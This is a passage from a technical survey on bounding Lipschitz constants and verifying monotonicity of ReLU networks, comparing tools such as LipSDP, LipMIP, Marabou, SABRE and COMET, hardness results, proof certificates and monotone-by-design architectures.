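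When both inputs of f lie between 0.6 and 1.4, the first neuron is always active, the third is always inactive and the second can be either, so the gradient is (3, 1) or (2, 3). Bound propagation gives ranges of 2 to 3 for the first component and 1 to 3 for the second, and therefore a Lipschitz bound of 3 + 3 = 6 in the ∞-norm. The true constant is 5, because the gradient is never (3, 3). When both inputs lie between 0.8 and 1.2, no neuron can switch and the bound is exact.

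Interval bounds are much weaker when many neurons are undecided. On any box around the origin, all three neurons can switch. The table gives the Euclidean bounds for f and g on such a box.

| Method | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| Bound propagation | 5.00 | 7.07 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 5.11 | 6.49 |
| LipSDP, or SeqLip with exact maximisation | 4.47 | 6.40 |
| True constant | 4.47 | 5.39 |

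Tools such as LipBaB tighten interval bounds by dividing the region into smaller parts and bounding each one separately. Enough splitting gives the exact constant, but the number of parts can grow exponentially.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) combines local information with semidefinite bounds. For a ball of radius r around a given point, it bounds the Lipschitz constant of each neuron's weighted sum and multiplies that bound by r. The product limits how far the sum can move from its value at the centre, which narrows the range of possible slopes for that neuron. The narrower ranges tighten the bounds for the next layer.

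The tests used random networks with up to 69 hidden layers of 120 neurons, with a limit of one hour per run. In another experiment, on a network with 29 hidden layers of 128 neurons, the product of norms was 3 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient at the centre of the ball had norm 0.0015. The most accurate variant's bound fell sharply once the ball's radius shrank to 1/25, and it came close to 0.0015 for small enough balls. The gradient norm at the centre is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over the ball, so the upper bound must be nearly exact for these small balls.

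Xu and Sivaranjani also report bounds more than 10⁷ times tighter than LipSDP's on some networks. Their bounds apply to a ball and LipSDP's to the whole space, so this does not mean that LipSDP overestimated the global constant by that factor. For large regions, they recommend the global method, which needs less computation.

LiPopt, by Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), uses polynomial optimisation, mainly for the ∞-norm. Its published form requires differentiable activation functions, but f shows the idea. If σₖ is the slope of neuron k and t₁ and t₂ lie between −1 and 1, the constant is at most the maximum of

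t₁·(3σ₁ − σ₂ + σ₃) + t₂·(σ₁ + 2σ₂ − 3σ₃)

over all slopes between 0 and 1. The maximum is 6, which is exact for f. For g the same approach gives 9 instead of 7, because it treats the slopes as independent. LiPopt bounds this maximum from above with a series of convex problems, where larger problems give tighter bounds. Each hidden layer raises the polynomial's degree by one, so the problems become expensive for deep networks.

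### Exact values by mixed-integer search

LipMIP, from Jordan and Dimakis, computes the exact constant on a bounded region in the 1-norm or the ∞-norm. It gives each neuron a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. If the neuron's weighted sum v always lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints

l·(1 − a) ≤ v ≤ u·a

make a match the sign of v. (The published version of these inequalities appears to contain a misprint that would exclude some valid inputs.)

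To compute the gradient, the program carries slopes backwards from the output. A slope s passes unchanged through an active neuron and becomes 0 at an inactive one, so the result is y = a·s. A mixed-integer linear program cannot multiply two variables. But if s always lies between l′ ≤ 0 and u′ ≥ 0, these linear constraints have the same effect:

l′·a ≤ y ≤ u′·a and s − u′·(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ s − l′·(1 − a).

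When a = 1, the second pair forces y = s, and when a = 0, the first pair forces y = 0. Bound propagation supplies the limits l, u, l′ and u′, so the region must be bounded. The solver then maximises the gradient's dual norm. The answer is exact for almost all networks, but false gradients at cell borders can make it wrong for a few.

Jordan and Dimakis used exact Lipschitz constants to measure the errors of other methods. They tested two sets of networks. Networks in the first set distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s and had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons. Networks in the second set had 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons. They tested the first set on small boxes around random points and the second on the whole unit cube. The table shows average errors and times for the ∞-norm.

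| Method | Type of answer | Digits, small boxes | Synthetic data, whole cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled gradients | Lower bound | −42%, 0.3 s | −33%, 0.3 s |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0%, 69 s | 0%, 39 s |
| LipMIP without whole-number constraints | Upper bound | +39%, 0.2 s | +362%, 0.03 s |
| Bound propagation (FastLip) | Upper bound | +63%, 0.002 s | +388%, 0.001 s |
| LipSDP-Network | Not guaranteed | +114%, 21 s | +39%, 2.7 s |
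| Greedy SeqLip | Estimate | +120%, 0.02 s | +99%, 0.02 s |
| Product of norms | Upper bound | +213%, under 0.001 s | +997%, under 0.001 s |

Bound propagation did better than LipSDP on the small boxes and much worse on the whole cube. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the last three methods, which bound the Euclidean constant over the whole space. Jordan and Dimakis converted these bounds to the ∞-norm by multiplying them by the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 28 for the digits. They applied the same factor to 1-norm constants, where it is unnecessary because a gradient's largest component never exceeds its Euclidean length. This accounts for most of the 16,147% error they report for LipSDP in the 1-norm.

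The largest networks in these experiments had three hidden layers of 40 neurons, far smaller than those ECLipsE can handle. Stopping the solver early saves little time unless a loose bound is acceptable. On random networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, the exact answer took 363 seconds on average, and stopping at a guaranteed gap of 10% still took 356. Stopping at a gap of 100% took 133 seconds, but the answers were 92% too high on average.

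### What a loose bound costs

Lipschitz bounds are often used to certify that a classifier's decision is stable. If the sign of h(x) determines the class and L is a valid bound, no input within distance |h(x)|/L of x can have a different class. Doubling L halves this certified radius.

The function h = f − 3 equals 2 at the point (1, 1). The product of norms certifies a radius of 2/6.71 ≈ 0.30, and the exact global constant certifies 2/4.47 ≈ 0.45. On the ball of radius 0.56 around (1, 1), the gradient is either (2, 3) or (3, 1), so the local constant is √13 ≈ 3.61. This certifies a radius of 0.55, which is the distance to the nearest input where h changes sign.

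The loss is more serious with many inputs. Here, the product of norms gives a certified radius a third smaller than the exact global constant does. That leaves 44% of the certified area with two inputs, but only about 0.5% of the certified volume with 13. For Scaman and Virmaux's network with nine hidden layers, the product of norms would make the certified radius more than 1,000 times too small.

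Loose bounds also weaken monotonicity checks. The earlier proof that f + x₁ is monotone in x₁ needs a slope bound of 3, which is the exact value. A bound of 3.03 would be only 1% too high, but it would leave monotonicity undecided.

### Why the hardness theorems leave room for good results

For networks with two hidden layers, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation ratio for the Lipschitz constant unless P = NP. Every polynomial-time method in this section must therefore give arbitrarily loose bounds on some networks. LipSDP's bounds can be arbitrarily loose even with one hidden layer, because they are at least the maximum over all activation patterns, which can be arbitrarily far above the true constant.

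These theorems do not imply that the bound for a particular trained network is loose. A user can check by comparing the upper bound with the steepest gradient that a search finds. The bound is too large by at most the ratio of the two. For f, LipSDP's upper bound equals the length of the gradient (4, −2), so the constant is √20.

For larger networks, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is often too wide to be informative. Scaman and Virmaux trained a convolutional network with nine hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits. Its product of norms was 4.5 million, and the steepest gradient they found had norm 108. The true constant could be anywhere between these values, though their search probably missed steeper gradients, as it did on the two-input networks. Evidence of tight bounds on trained networks comes mostly from small networks and small regions. Some designers avoid the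 problem by building networks to have a known limit on their Lipschitz constant.

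## How do existing tools check monotonicity, and how far do they get?

Even a slightly loose Lipschitz bound can leave it unclear whether a network is monotone, so most tools check monotonicity directly. Some search for a linear region where the slope is negative, and others compare two copies of the network given different inputs. Unless P = NP, none of them can be sound, complete and polynomial-time on every network.

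### Minimising the slope

Liu and colleagues use mixed-integer programming to find the smallest slope. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aₖ·ReLU(vₖ), where vₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ is the weighted sum plus bias of neuron k. Let zₖ be 1 if neuron k is active and 0 if not. The program is

minimise Σ aₖ·wₖᵢ·zₖ, subject to lₖ·(1 − zₖ) ≤ vₖ ≤ uₖ·zₖ for every k,

where x ranges over a box and lₖ and uₖ are the lowest and highest values of vₖ on it. The constraints are the same as in LipMIP, the exact Lipschitz tool, and the objective is the slope in input i. If the minimum is at least 0, f is monotone in input i.

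For the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the objective is z₁ − z₂. No x gives the value −1, so the program certifies the function as monotone. The solver rarely needs the exact minimum, because it keeps a lower bound that rises during the search and can stop once that bound reaches 0.

The method is sound because the pattern of every cell satisfies the constraints. It is complete except in degenerate cases where vₖ is exactly 0. The constraints then allow either value of zₖ, which can produce the same kind of false slope that PyTorch returns at cell borders.

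Liu and colleagues also check single data points. Given a point x, they ask whether lowering some of its monotone inputs can raise the output. This program needs the neurons' values as well as their on-off states, so it gives each neuron an output y with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ u·z and y ≤ v − l·(1 − z).

When z = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = v. When z = 0, the first and third force y = 0.

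For smooth activation functions, the check replaces each neuron's derivative with a step function that bounds it. The check remains sound, and finer steps make it more accurate but require more on-off variables.

Liu and colleagues use the verifier in a training loop. Each training step penalises negative slopes at 1,024 random points. If the trained network fails verification, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. At first the smallest slope always ended up slightly below zero, so they added a small margin b to the penalty. The printed formula, max(b, −slope)², does not discourage slopes between −b and 0, so it is probably a misprint. A heavy penalty sometimes made training fail, and they then had to lower the learning rate.

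Verifying the monotonicity of a network with 100 hidden neurons on the COMPAS data took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core machine. Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 binary variables.

### Deeper networks, two layers at a time

In a deeper network, the slope is a sum over all paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active. Liu and colleagues first consider a program with one extra variable per path. A network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons has 20³ = 8,000 paths, and they expect that solvers could not handle a network of this size within, say, an hour.

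That obstacle comes from the encoding. LipMIP needs only one product per neuron, or 60 for this network. It took about a minute on average for digit classifiers of this size, but only on small boxes. It could check monotonicity if its objective were changed from the size of the gradient to the gradient's i-th component.

Liu and colleagues split the network into blocks of two consecutive layers, so that each block has one hidden layer, and verify each block separately. This is sound because a composition of increasing functions is increasing. In the layers between blocks, they constrain half of the neurons and disconnect the other half from the monotone inputs, which lets the disconnected neurons respond freely to the remaining inputs.

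The block check can reject monotone networks for two reasons. First, a later block may compensate for a decrease in an earlier one. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, the first block outputs p = 2x and q = 1 − x, and the second block adds them. The result, 1 + x, is monotone, but the check rejects the network because q falls as x rises.

The other reason is that each block must be monotone on a whole box of inputs, including combinations that the previous block never produces. If the first block outputs p = q = x, the second could compute

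p + q − 2·ReLU(p − q − ½).

This falls as p rises when p > q + ½. But p and q are always equal, so the network's output is 2x.

To avoid such rejections, Liu and colleagues apply the training penalty to every block. The resulting networks were at least as accurate as the alternatives they tested. On COMPAS, a certified network with three hidden layers and 23,112 parameters classified 68.8% of test cases correctly. Monotone decision trees reached 68.5%, and a deep lattice network, which is monotone by design, reached 67.9%. They also certified networks for predicting blog comments, loan defaults and chest disease. The blog data had 276 features, too many for random sampling to cover well, so they added a layer that compressed the non-monotone features to 10 numbers.

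A much simpler test is to multiply the weights along each path and accept the network if no product is negative. In one of the certified networks, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had a negative product, so it would have failed this test.

### Two copies in an existing verifier

With a two-copy encoding, one can use a general-purpose verifier instead of writing a new program for slopes. Boetius and Leue give a common format for these encodings that uses two small helper networks. The first turns each point of a box into the inputs that need comparing. The second takes those inputs and the outputs of the network f on them, and returns a number that is non-negative exactly when the outputs are acceptable. Joining the helpers to two copies of f produces one large network, and the property holds if its output is never negative on the box.

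| Property | Points of the box | Inputs to compare | Must be non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in input i | x and a second value s for input i | x with xᵢ replaced by min(xᵢ, s), and x with xᵢ replaced by max(xᵢ, s) | Second output minus first |
| Lipschitz bound L | x and y | x and y | L·‖x − y‖∞ − \|f(x) − f(y)\| |
| Global robustness | x and an offset τ with entries between −ε and ε | x, and x + τ moved back into the domain if it falls outside | δ − \|difference in outputs\| |

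The first row includes the correction to Boetius and Leue's monotonicity formula. ReLU networks can compute every expression in the table exactly, so the encoding adds no error and the verifier keeps any soundness or completeness guarantee it has. The domain must be a bounded box. Boetius and Leue name α,β-CROWN as a promising verifier because it already accepts networks with this kind of structure, but they ran no experiments.

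*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* reports experiments that run the verifier Marabou on two copies of a network, but they test robustness and fairness rather than monotonicity. If the network classifies x with confidence above a threshold κ, it must give the same class to any x′ that is close to x or that differs from it in a sensitive attribute such as gender. The threshold exempts uncertain decisions near a class boundary, but it also means that a network whose confidence never exceeds κ passes automatically.

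A classifier's confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns its outputs into probabilities. Marabou is complete for piecewise linear networks but cannot represent softmax, so the method approximates it with linear pieces. The results are sound, but the method can raise false alarms for networks with three or more classes. With three classes, the error in confidence can reach about 0.17.

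The tests used four networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on data about credit, income, recidivism and law students. Most runs took less than a minute. For a German credit network, Marabou proved fairness with respect to gender in 10 seconds at κ = 0.5. For the COMPAS network, it found a counterexample to fairness with respect to ethnicity in 26 seconds at κ = 0.99, but needed 171 minutes to prove fairness at κ = 0.999. The network's true confidence on the counterexample was 0.969, so fairness remained undecided for thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999.

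A monotonicity check on a two-class network would not need this approximation. Xu and colleagues point out that the function that converts such a network's output to a probability is increasing. The check can therefore use the value before the conversion, which Marabou can handle exactly.

### Why the copies need to be bounded together

Many verifiers save time by replacing each undecided neuron with linear limits. If a neuron's weighted sum v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, they let its output y take any value that satisfies

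y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y ≤ u·(v − l)/(u − l).

These limits form a triangle around the graph of ReLU. Letting z take fractional values in the mixed-integer encoding gives the same triangle.

Applying the triangle relaxation to each copy separately discards most of the relation between them. For ReLU(x) on the interval from −1 to 1, the relaxation allows any output from 0 to ½ at x = 0. Two copies that both receive x = 0 can therefore output ½ and 0, so the verifier has to allow for a drop of ½ in the output even though the inputs are identical. Encoding the exact relation between the inputs does not help, because the relaxation still allows a range of outputs for the same input.

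The errors add up over the neurons. In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂), the function f + x₁ is monotone in x₁. On the square [−1, 1]², however, separate triangles only show that raising x₁ lowers f + x₁ by at most 5.5. The verifier reaches this worst case when the two points being compared are identical, where the true change is 0.

Relational methods instead bound the difference between the copies, as LipSDP does. If a neuron's weighted sum changes by Δv, its output changes by an amount between 0 and Δv. Suppose x₁ rises by t. The first neuron's output then changes by between 0 and 3t, the second's by between −t and 0, and the third's by between 0 and t. The added term x₁ contributes t, so the total change is at least 0 − t + 0 + t = 0, which proves that f + x₁ is monotone.

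This argument doesn't depend on which neurons are active, so it cannot certify that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is monotone. It shows only that the output falls by at most t. RaVeN, an earlier relational verifier, therefore also tracks each neuron's range. If a neuron is inactive in both copies, for example, its output difference must be 0.

In deeper layers, the sign of Δv may be unknown. If Δv lies between −p and q, with p and q positive, the possible pairs (Δv, Δy) fill two triangles that meet at the origin. RaVeN encloses both in one region with straight sides:

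−p·(q − Δv)/(p + q) ≤ Δy ≤ q·(Δv + p)/(p + q).

For p = q = 1 and Δv = 0, this again allows an output difference of up to ½ between equal values.

The tool SABRE reduces this error by considering Δv < 0 and Δv > 0 as separate cases, each involving only one triangle. It estimates which difference to split next to tighten the final bound most (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*). In their tests on 817 global robustness problems, SABRE solved more problems in less time than methods that split on the state of individual neurons.

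SABRE is sound but incomplete. Even when the sign of every Δv is known, SABRE bounds each Δy only between 0 and Δv, and the exact value depends on where the neuron switches. In a monotonicity check, only one input changes, so the signs in the first hidden layer are known from the start. For a network with one hidden layer, splitting on signs, as SABRE does, would therefore not help, and a tool would have to split on the neurons' states instead.

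### Visiting every cell

Xu and colleagues check monotonicity by visiting the cells one after another. Their algorithm starts in the cell containing any chosen point. In a network with one hidden layer, it flips the neurons' states in the activation pattern one at a time, each time solving a linear program to see whether any point of the domain has the new pattern. If so, it adds the new cell to a queue. The algorithm ends when the queue is empty. In each cell, it only has to check the sign of one gradient component.

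The algorithm first removes neurons that never switch inside the domain, because they don't need to be flipped. For deeper networks, it finds the cells of the first hidden layer and then repeats the search inside each cell for the next layer.

The method covers any closed, bounded, convex domain, and Xu and colleagues prove that it misses no cell. It is sound and complete if the linear program accepts only full-dimensional cells. The published version also accepts patterns that occur only at a single point, which can cause the same false alarms as the mixed-integer method. One fix is to require every inequality to hold with some slack.

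The search has the advantage over mixed-integer programming that it finds every place where monotonicity fails, but in the worst case the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of neurons that switch inside the domain. Xu and colleagues demonstrated the monotonicity check only on their network with two inputs and 20 neurons, in a small box that overlapped five cells, one of which violated monotonicity.

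### Finding violations and repairing them

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman et al., 2020) uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical combination of linear inequalities has a solution, to search for pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity. Each neuron is encoded as two rules, one setting its output equal to its pre-activation value when that value is positive, and the other setting its output to zero otherwise. The search is sound and complete on a bounded box, but slow. Finding the worst violating pair for one feature took 48 minutes for a network trained on Auto MPG, a dataset of cars and their fuel consumption.

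The tool COMET avoids searching over pairs of inputs and instead repairs each prediction when a user requests it. Given an input x, it considers all inputs that match x except for lower or equal values of the monotone features, and returns the highest output among them in place of f(x). The resulting function, called the upper envelope, is always monotone because raising a monotone feature only adds candidates to the search. A lower envelope works the same way, using the lowest output among inputs whose monotone features are higher or equal.

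In the running example with x₂ = 0, f equals −x₁ for negative x₁ and 4x₁ for positive x₁. If x₁ ranges from −2 to 2, the upper envelope stays at 2 until x₁ = 0.5 and then follows 4x₁. The lower envelope is 0 up to x₁ = 0 and then also follows 4x₁.

With one monotone feature, each search covers only a line segment. If the network has one hidden layer of n neurons, its output along the segment has at most n + 1 straight pieces, so n + 2 evaluations are enough to find the maximum. But the output of a deep network can have exponentially many pieces. With several monotone features, COMET has to search over all those features jointly, because combining separate searches does not always produce a monotone function.

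On Auto MPG, the envelope added a few seconds to each prediction, and the time grew with the size of the network. Ordinary training had left many violations. For some features, half of the Auto MPG points had a counterexample, and on another dataset the share reached 98%. Repairing the predictions had little effect on accuracy. The mean squared error on Auto MPG was 9.33 before and between 9.19 and 9.63 after, depending on the features. On two classification datasets, accuracy did not change.

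COMET can also add the counterexamples to the training data, with new labels, and retrain. On average, this removed 62% of the counterexamples among the test points. It reduced the error on a house-price dataset from 14.37 to 11.66 when the monotone feature was the crime rate. Some violations usually remained, so retraining does not guarantee monotonicity without the envelope.

### How large the tested networks are

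The table lists the guarantees and the main tests. "Complete" assumes unlimited time and ignores the degenerate cases described above.

| Method | Sound | Complete | Property tested | Network and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope minimisation (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Monotonicity | One hidden layer of 100 neurons, under 4 s |
| Block check (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | No | Monotonicity | Three hidden layers, 23,112 parameters, certified |
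| Two copies on Marabou | Yes | Only with two classes | Robustness, fairness | Up to 50 neurons, from seconds to 171 min |
| Relational splitting (Fukuda and colleagues) | Yes | No | Global robustness | 817 problems, more solved than with neuron splitting |
| Cell traversal (Xu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Monotonicity | 20 neurons, violation found |
| Search for pairs (Sivaraman and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Monotonicity | Auto MPG network, 48 min for one feature |

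The largest of these networks proved globally monotone has 23,112 parameters, and its training was designed to make the proof easy. The block check might well reject an ordinary network of the same size, even a monotone one. The running times are hard to compare because the experiments used different machines, networks and questions.

Tests on aircraft collision avoidance use larger networks than most monotonicity tests, but they check other properties. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Fukuda and colleagues used ACAS Xu to test global robustness. Xu and colleagues checked three safety rules about which advice the networks may give in certain situations. For two of the rules, checking the first cell was enough to identify every network that broke them. For the third, the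 search usually found a violation within about 10,000 cells.

Those short runs give little indication of how long a proof of monotonicity would take. A search can stop at the first violation, but cell traversal has to visit every cell in the domain to prove that a network is monotone.

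## What can a verifier promise about monotonicity?

Unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and polynomial-time on every ReLU network, so a tool has to give up one of these properties or accept only some networks. Which one it gives up determines what its answers guarantee.

A slow but complete verifier, such as one based on mixed-integer programming, eventually returns a proof or a violation, but users may not be able to wait. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that included 50 monotonicity queries on 31 ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with a time limit that averaged about 100 seconds per query. A complete verifier that runs out of time returns no answer, just as an incomplete one might.

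SuperSimple, one of the tools in the contest, is an incomplete verifier. It searches for a violation, then tries to prove the property by bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if neither works. An "unknown" could mean that the network is monotone but the bounds are too loose to prove it, or that the search missed a violation.

An unfinished check can still be useful. Liu and colleagues point out that most mixed-integer solvers can stop at any time and report a valid lower bound on the slope. If that bound is −s, raising xᵢ by r lowers the output by at most s·r. Adding s·xᵢ to the output makes the network monotone in xᵢ, but it changes the predictions.

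SobolBox, another tool in the contest, samples the network, searches for extreme outputs near the best samples, and reports that a property holds if none of the outputs it found violate it. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The contest gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one.

### Violations have short proofs, but monotonicity may not

Two inputs are enough to prove that a network is not monotone. Anyone can check that they differ only in xᵢ and run the network on both. The only complication is rounding. In earlier contests, a counterexample could miss the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers required the inputs to meet the specification exactly. If the outputs met it only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted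 the counterexample still got its points, but the organisers did not penalise other tools for having proved the property.

No proof format is likely to give every monotone network a monotonicity proof of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. If one did, monotonicity would be in NP. Because monotonicity is coNP-complete, every other problem in coNP would then be in NP too, and the two classes would be equal. So unless NP = coNP, every format whose proofs can be checked in polynomial time leaves some monotone networks without a short proof. A more powerful verifier would not help, because the obstacle is the length of the proof, not the time needed to find it.

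This relies on the assumption that NP ≠ coNP, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, then NP = coNP, but nobody has shown the converse. Most researchers believe both assumptions are true.

### Verifiers that produce proofs

Some verifiers write down a proof that a separate program can check. For the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the proof splits into cases:

- If the first neuron is active, the slope is at least 1 − 1 = 0.
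- If neither neuron is active, the slope is 0.
- If only the second is active, then x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ −1. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −1, so this case is impossible.

The cases form a tree. By Farkas' lemma, a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative multiples of them add up to a contradiction like 0 ≤ −1. The proof lists the multipliers for each impossible case, here 1 and 1. The checker only has to confirm that the multipliers are non-negative, the variables cancel, and the right-hand side is negative, as *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains.

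Each case is quick to check, but there may be very many, since the number of splits can be exponential in the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) measured proof sizes for the verifier Marabou on 180 safety queries about ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons. The proofs averaged about 302,000 vectors of multipliers, and Marabou ran out of memory on 57 queries.

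Many of these vectors prove intermediate bounds that the final contradictions never use. Isac and colleagues trace which bounds each contradiction depends on and delete the rest. The simplest version of their method cut the average proof to about 59,000 vectors and the average checking time from 66 seconds to 9, but verification took 13% longer. Marabou no longer ran out of memory, but it still reached the five-hour limit on 29 queries. A two-copy monotonicity check on the same networks would involve 600 neurons. *PICID* (2025) also uses proofs during the search, to identify which combinations of neuron states it can rule out.

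Proofs matter because verifiers are complicated programs. An AI coding assistant wrote most of vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 contest, over two months. Another entrant, Agate, submitted invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug. Running the network on a counterexample shows whether it is valid, but a false claim of monotonicity could go unnoticed without a proof.

The checker can have errors too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as fractions and checking them exactly. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first checker for network verification that has been proved correct. *TorchLean* (2026) takes bounds from outside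 solvers and checks them in Lean, a language for writing machine-checked proofs.

None of this helps if the formula describes the wrong property, as Boetius and Leue's printed monotonicity formula does.

### Allowing small drops

Allowing the output to fall by a small amount does not make verification easier in the worst case. In Wurm's 3-SAT network, the largest drop is either 0 or 1, so a verifier that ignores drops below 0.99 still has to solve 3-SAT. In the earlier 3-SAT network with one hidden layer, the largest drop is either 0 or ½, so the same is true for any fixed tolerance below ½.

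Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 turns the drop of 1 into a drop of 1,000, so the problem is hard for every fixed tolerance. A tolerance is still useful for ignoring rounding errors, and a loose bound may be enough to prove that drops are small.

### Random tests

Suppose the formula in Wurm's construction has 50 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment. A violation can occur only where the input for every variable is on the correct side of ½, so violations occupy at most 2⁻⁵⁰ of the cube, or about one part in 10¹⁵. A billion random tests would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding one. At a billion tests per second, it would take at least nine days to have an even chance of finding one. With 100 variables, it would take at least 28 trillion years.

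A search that follows the output's gradient does no better from a random starting point, because the output is constant outside that small region and its gradient there is zero.

Random tests that find no violation support a statistical claim. If a randomly drawn pair of inputs violates monotonicity with probability p, the chance that N independent pairs all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). This bound is about 5% when p = 3/N. So if a million pairs all pass, we can say with 95% confidence that a randomly drawn pair violates monotonicity with probability at most 3 in a million.

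That probability applies only to pairs drawn the way the test pairs were. Uniformly random inputs may look nothing like real loan applicants, and someone who wants to exploit a violation will not choose inputs at random. The claim also places no limit on the size of a violation. The 50-variable network would almost certainly pass a million tests, and the statistical claim about it would be true, but a violation can still take its output from its maximum to its minimum.

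### Grids

Testing a regular grid of points gives a guarantee if a valid Lipschitz bound is available. Let the domain be the unit cube, let L be a Lipschitz bound in the ∞-norm, and let the grid have spacing h. Suppose that increasing xᵢ from one grid point to the next never lowers the output.

If two inputs x and x′ differ only in xᵢ, with x′ having the higher value, rounding both to their nearest grid points moves each coordinate by at most h/2 and so changes each output by at most L·h/2. Rounding doesn't reverse their order, so the output at the rounded x′ is at least as high as at the rounded x. The output at x′ can therefore be lower than at x by at most L·h/2 + L·h/2 = L·h.

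To limit drops to δ, the spacing must be δ/L, which takes about (L/δ + 1)ᵈ points for d inputs. For L = 5 and δ = 0.1, that is:

| Inputs | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,601 |
| 5 | 345 million |
| 13 | 1.6 × 10²² |

With 13 inputs and 100 neurons in one hidden layer, the grid would have about two million times as many points as the network can have cells. Listing the cells would also determine exactly whether the network is monotone, whereas checking grid points can miss a small drop between neighbouring points, however fine the grid.

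A loose Lipschitz bound requires even more grid points. For Scaman and Virmaux's network with two inputs and nine hidden layers, using the product of norms instead of the steepest gradient they found would multiply the number of grid points by about a million.

### Smaller domains

Checking a smaller domain is easier only if the domain overlaps fewer cells. The networks built from the hemisphere problem have no biases, so even a tiny box around the origin overlaps every cell, and checking monotonicity there is as hard as checking it on the whole space.

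Verifying monotonicity also remains hard when only whole-number inputs are allowed, because in Wurm's construction a satisfiable formula always gives a violation between two inputs whose coordinates are all 0 or 1.

Fixing some inputs can help much more. If the nine COMPAS features that need not be monotone are fixed at one defendant's values, a network with 100 neurons in one hidden layer has at most about 4.1 million cells, compared with 8 × 10¹⁵ for all 13 inputs. A verifier could check that many, but the result would apply only to people who share those nine values.

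### Non-negative weights

A designer can use a type of network that is always monotone instead of checking a finished network. The simplest way is to make all weights on xᵢ in the first layer, and all weights in later layers, nonnegative. Raising xᵢ then never lowers any neuron's value or the output. Anyone can check this from the signs of the weights.

The drawback is that such a ReLU network is always convex, as Liu and colleagues note. It is convex even in inputs in which it need not be monotone. A convex function cannot rise and then level off, as a risk score might once a risk factor is high.

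The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for example, is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at both x = 1 and x = 2. A convex function's value at 1 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 2. If a convex function is within e of this one at all three points, then 1 − e is at most ½ + e, so e is at least ¼. More training or extra neurons therefore cannot bring a convex network's error below ¼.

Liu and colleagues compared several network designs on 27 two-input functions, each with a cubic term that is concave over part of its range. Their own networks, which they train freely and then verify, fitted the functions better than networks with non-negative weights or deep lattice networks. They also report that min-max networks can approximate any monotone function in theory but perform poorly in practice.

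### A Lipschitz bound plus a linear term

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, introduced a less restrictive design, and Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, developed it further. It starts with a network g whose Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm is at most λ and adds a linear term:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (the sum of the monotone inputs).

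As any monotone input increases, g falls at a rate of at most λ and the linear term rises at least that fast, so f never falls.

Nolte and colleagues keep g within the bound by rescaling the weights during training so that the product of the layers' 1-norms is at most λ. To compute a layer's 1-norm, sum the absolute weights leaving each input and take the largest sum. In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂), the absolute weights leaving x₁ total 5, those leaving x₂ total 6, and each neuron has output weight 1. The product is 6, which proves that f + 6x₁ is monotone in x₁. In fact, f + x₁ is also monotone in x₁, but proving that requires examining the slopes more closely.

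A Euclidean bound of λ would also guarantee monotonicity, but it would rule out more functions. With two monotone inputs, the gradient of g would lie in a disc of radius λ around (0, 0). Adding the linear term moves the disc's centre to (λ, λ), so the disc no longer contains (0, 0) and the output could never be flat in both inputs at once. Under the 1-norm bound, each slope can take any value from 0 to 2λ independently.

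ReLU neurons cause a different restriction. Nolte and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks cannot compute |x| if the norms of their layers limit the Lipschitz constant to 1. In this design, f therefore cannot level off at both ends if g has one hidden layer of ReLUs. The following argument has not been peer reviewed.

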